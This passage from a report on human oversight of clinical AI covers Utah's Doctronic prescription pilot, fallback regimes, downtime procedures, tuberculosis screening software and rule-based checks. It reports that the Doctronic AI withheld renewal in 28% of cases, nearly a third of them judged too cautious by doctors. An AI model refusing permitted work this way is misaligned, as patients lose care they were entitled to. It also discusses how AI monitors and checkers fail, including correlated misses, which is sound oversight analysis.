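Dai and colleagues argue that a fallback should be a "designed operating regime" rather than something people improvise. In their scheme, a breach of a hard limit reduces the actions the AI may take, repeated breaches switch it to a cautious policy, and a lasting high-risk state requires a person to authorise each action. The first two responses work without extra reviewers, but the third would fail when the risk is high because a reviewer is missing, unless the organisation has someone else to call.

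### Downtime procedures

Hospitals have long experience of working without their electronic records. During planned maintenance or a fault, staff use read-only copies of the record, paper order forms and the telephone, then enter what they wrote into the system afterwards. US security rules require hospitals to plan how they will operate in such emergencies. Ransomware attacks have forced some hospitals to work on paper for weeks, so these procedures have been tested under severe conditions with real patients, unlike ClinGuard's breaker.

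A standing blood-test schedule can use the same preparation, such as storing forms on the ward and having staff practise with them. Downtime also shows why recovery needs its own staff time, because while doctors resume their normal work, someone has to enter the paper orders and find any that went missing.

Everyone can see when a record system is down, but an AI system looks the same whether or not anyone is checking it. The invented hospital therefore shows the current state of review, with the name of the reviewer on duty, on every screen that displays the AI's output. The triggers for restricting the AI also have to be automatic where possible, because a nurse who is too busy to answer alerts may also be too busy to report the problem.

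### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process prescription renewals for people in Utah, under an agreement that temporarily relaxes some state rules. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer questions and pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). This is a rare case, though outside a hospital, in which a regulator has agreed in advance how human review of a clinical AI will shrink.

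Sources disagree about how the reviews are counted. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the AI handles that class itself. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute says that doctors check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Nonalgorithmic reports 250 reviews per group of medicines before the prescription goes out and 1,000 after. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the second phase will sample 10% of cases. The difference matters for staffing because ten classes of medicine would need 2,500 advance reviews if the 250 applied to each class, but only 250 if it applied to all patients together.

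Completing a set number of reviews is weak evidence unless the rules also limit the number of errors. Even if doctors found no errors in 250 requests, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%. Doctronic's agreement also requires the company to report performance benchmarks for each phase.

Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors were still checking every renewal seven months after the launch. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. No second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, so this step could only raise the approval rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

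The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of these decisions too cautious. If the AI could issue every renewal it recommended without review, doctors would still have to handle 28 of every 100 requests, about nine of them unnecessarily. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more, which would reduce doctors' work but could also let through renewals that should have gone to a doctor.

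The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, according to data the company gave the state (reported by KUER and cited by Nonalgorithmic). That is at most 26%, far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal. The two figures may measure different stages, since some patients may have given up before the AI made a recommendation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report every month how often its doctors agree with the AI. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a plan, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time. But the required monthly figures don't include how many doctors were reviewing or how long they took, and a monthly report can't reveal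 a shortage of reviewers that lasts one weekend.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the state's AI refill programme. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the state pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every refill. The state will not be able to give that answer once the AI works alone. It kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), so it has already limited the AI to fewer kinds of action.

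About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Those early months can't show whether reduced review is safe, because doctors were still authorising every request.

Newer agreements in Utah add more control. HealthDay reports that August AI, which plans to renew medicines for long-term conditions, needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Nolla Health's acne service instead moves to lighter review after a set number of patients. A doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, checks those for the next 400 afterwards in weekly batches, and then checks at least 10% once a month. Reviewing prescriptions after they go out is easier to defend for acne creams, whose most likely side effects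 are redness, dryness or peeling, than for a heart drug. These pilots had barely begun in the autumn of 2026, so there is no evidence yet on how well they return to closer review.

### When the AI may do better than a tired reviewer

If hospitals restrict AI whenever reviewers are scarce, patients may lose its help when they need it most. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a Utah hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A reliable AI may also make fewer mistakes than the exhausted doctor who is supposed to correct it.

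Tuberculosis screening supports this argument. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays in parts of sub-Saharan Africa where no trained reader is present. In an early study in Tanzania, the software scored 0.84 at telling people with tuberculosis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A radiologist might do better, but a patient in a remote clinic may not have access to one. Applying the hospital's rule there would remove the only available way to get the X-ray read.

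Brown and Yamoah see the same programmes as a warning. When the software misses a case, the patient may go home untreated and infect others. Patients have no formal way to ask for a human opinion, and many don't know that software was used to assess their X-ray. Brown and Yamoah want a requirement that humans can override the software, even in these clinics.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes, but doesn't test, letting the AI do more, not less, when the reviewer is overloaded. The reviewer is a sailor on a submarine who checks security alerts while also tracking nearby ships. When sensors suggest that the sailor is overloaded, the AI would handle more alerts itself and show only the riskiest step of the most serious ones. But if the submarine's outside connections are active, which makes a real attack more likely,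 it would show more alerts even when the sailor is busy. Conklin and colleagues also require regular forced checks and a record of everything the AI handles alone, because they expect an overloaded person to become too trusting.

The objection is weak for deterioration alerts. An alert can't examine a patient or give treatment, and sending more alerts doesn't help when no nurse can respond. The objection is stronger for an agent that completes a task itself. Suppose the invented hospital's agent gets 2% of blood-test orders wrong, but hurried doctors writing them by hand get 4% wrong. Replacing the agent with those doctors would raise wrong orders from 2.4 to 4.8 a day and take three hours of their time. The hospital has to compare the AI with the procedure that would replace it, which may be much worse than careful review.

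That comparison needs the AI's error rate on the hospital's own patients, measured before any reviewer corrects its outputs. The measurement should cover nights and busy periods as well as ordinary days. A flu outbreak can make the AI less reliable as well as the staff, because it brings in patients unlike those the AI usually handles. If the AI's error rate rose from 2% to 6% during the outbreak, its advantage over the hurried doctors would disappear.

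The hospital should also count severe errors separately. To rule out a severe-error rate above 0.1%, doctors would have to check about 3,000 orders and find no severe errors, which would take 50 hours at a minute per order. A trial would provide better evidence. When review fell below standard, the hospital could randomly assign wards either to keep the agent's autonomy or to switch to the standing schedule, then compare missed tests, unneeded tests and harm. The trial would be easier to justify for routine blood tests than for drug doses.

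### Checks that don't need a reviewer

An independent technical check can sometimes replace a person. Fixed rules can block a duplicate blood test, a dose above a set limit or a drug to which the patient is allergic. They can also use information that the AI didn't, such as the laboratory's own list of tests already in progress. Fatigue doesn't affect them, but they catch only the errors that someone thought to write a rule for.

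ClinGuard includes checks of this kind. Wu and colleagues tested it by introducing faults such as an invented policy number, out-of-date patient information, or a claim that an unfinished task was complete. The software intercepted 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in records from real patients. But the researchers based the faults on ClinGuard's own rules, so the figures don't show how many naturally occurring errors it would catch. ClinGuard also approved none of the proposed actions, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests can't show how it would handle a normal flow of good orders.

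A check that replaces a reviewer should catch at least as many real errors as the reviewer did, including the severe ones. Of the agent's 90 unflagged orders a day, 1.8 are wrong. If rules caught 60% of those errors, they would stop about 1.1 a day, more than the 0.7 that doctors would stop by checking all 90 orders. The hospital could then keep the agent running without those doctors if the errors the rules miss are mostly harmless.

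A second AI model is a weaker substitute if it learned from similar data. If two checks each miss 40% of errors and their failures are independent, only 16% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 40% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. The hospital has to measure this overlap by running both checks on the same wrong orders.

In the invented hospital, orders that a check blocks follow the standing schedule until the next morning, because a faulty rule could fill a doctor's queue overnight if they all went to her. If the result will decide a drug dose, the software calls the on-call doctor instead. If the check itself stops working, the agent stops placing orders.
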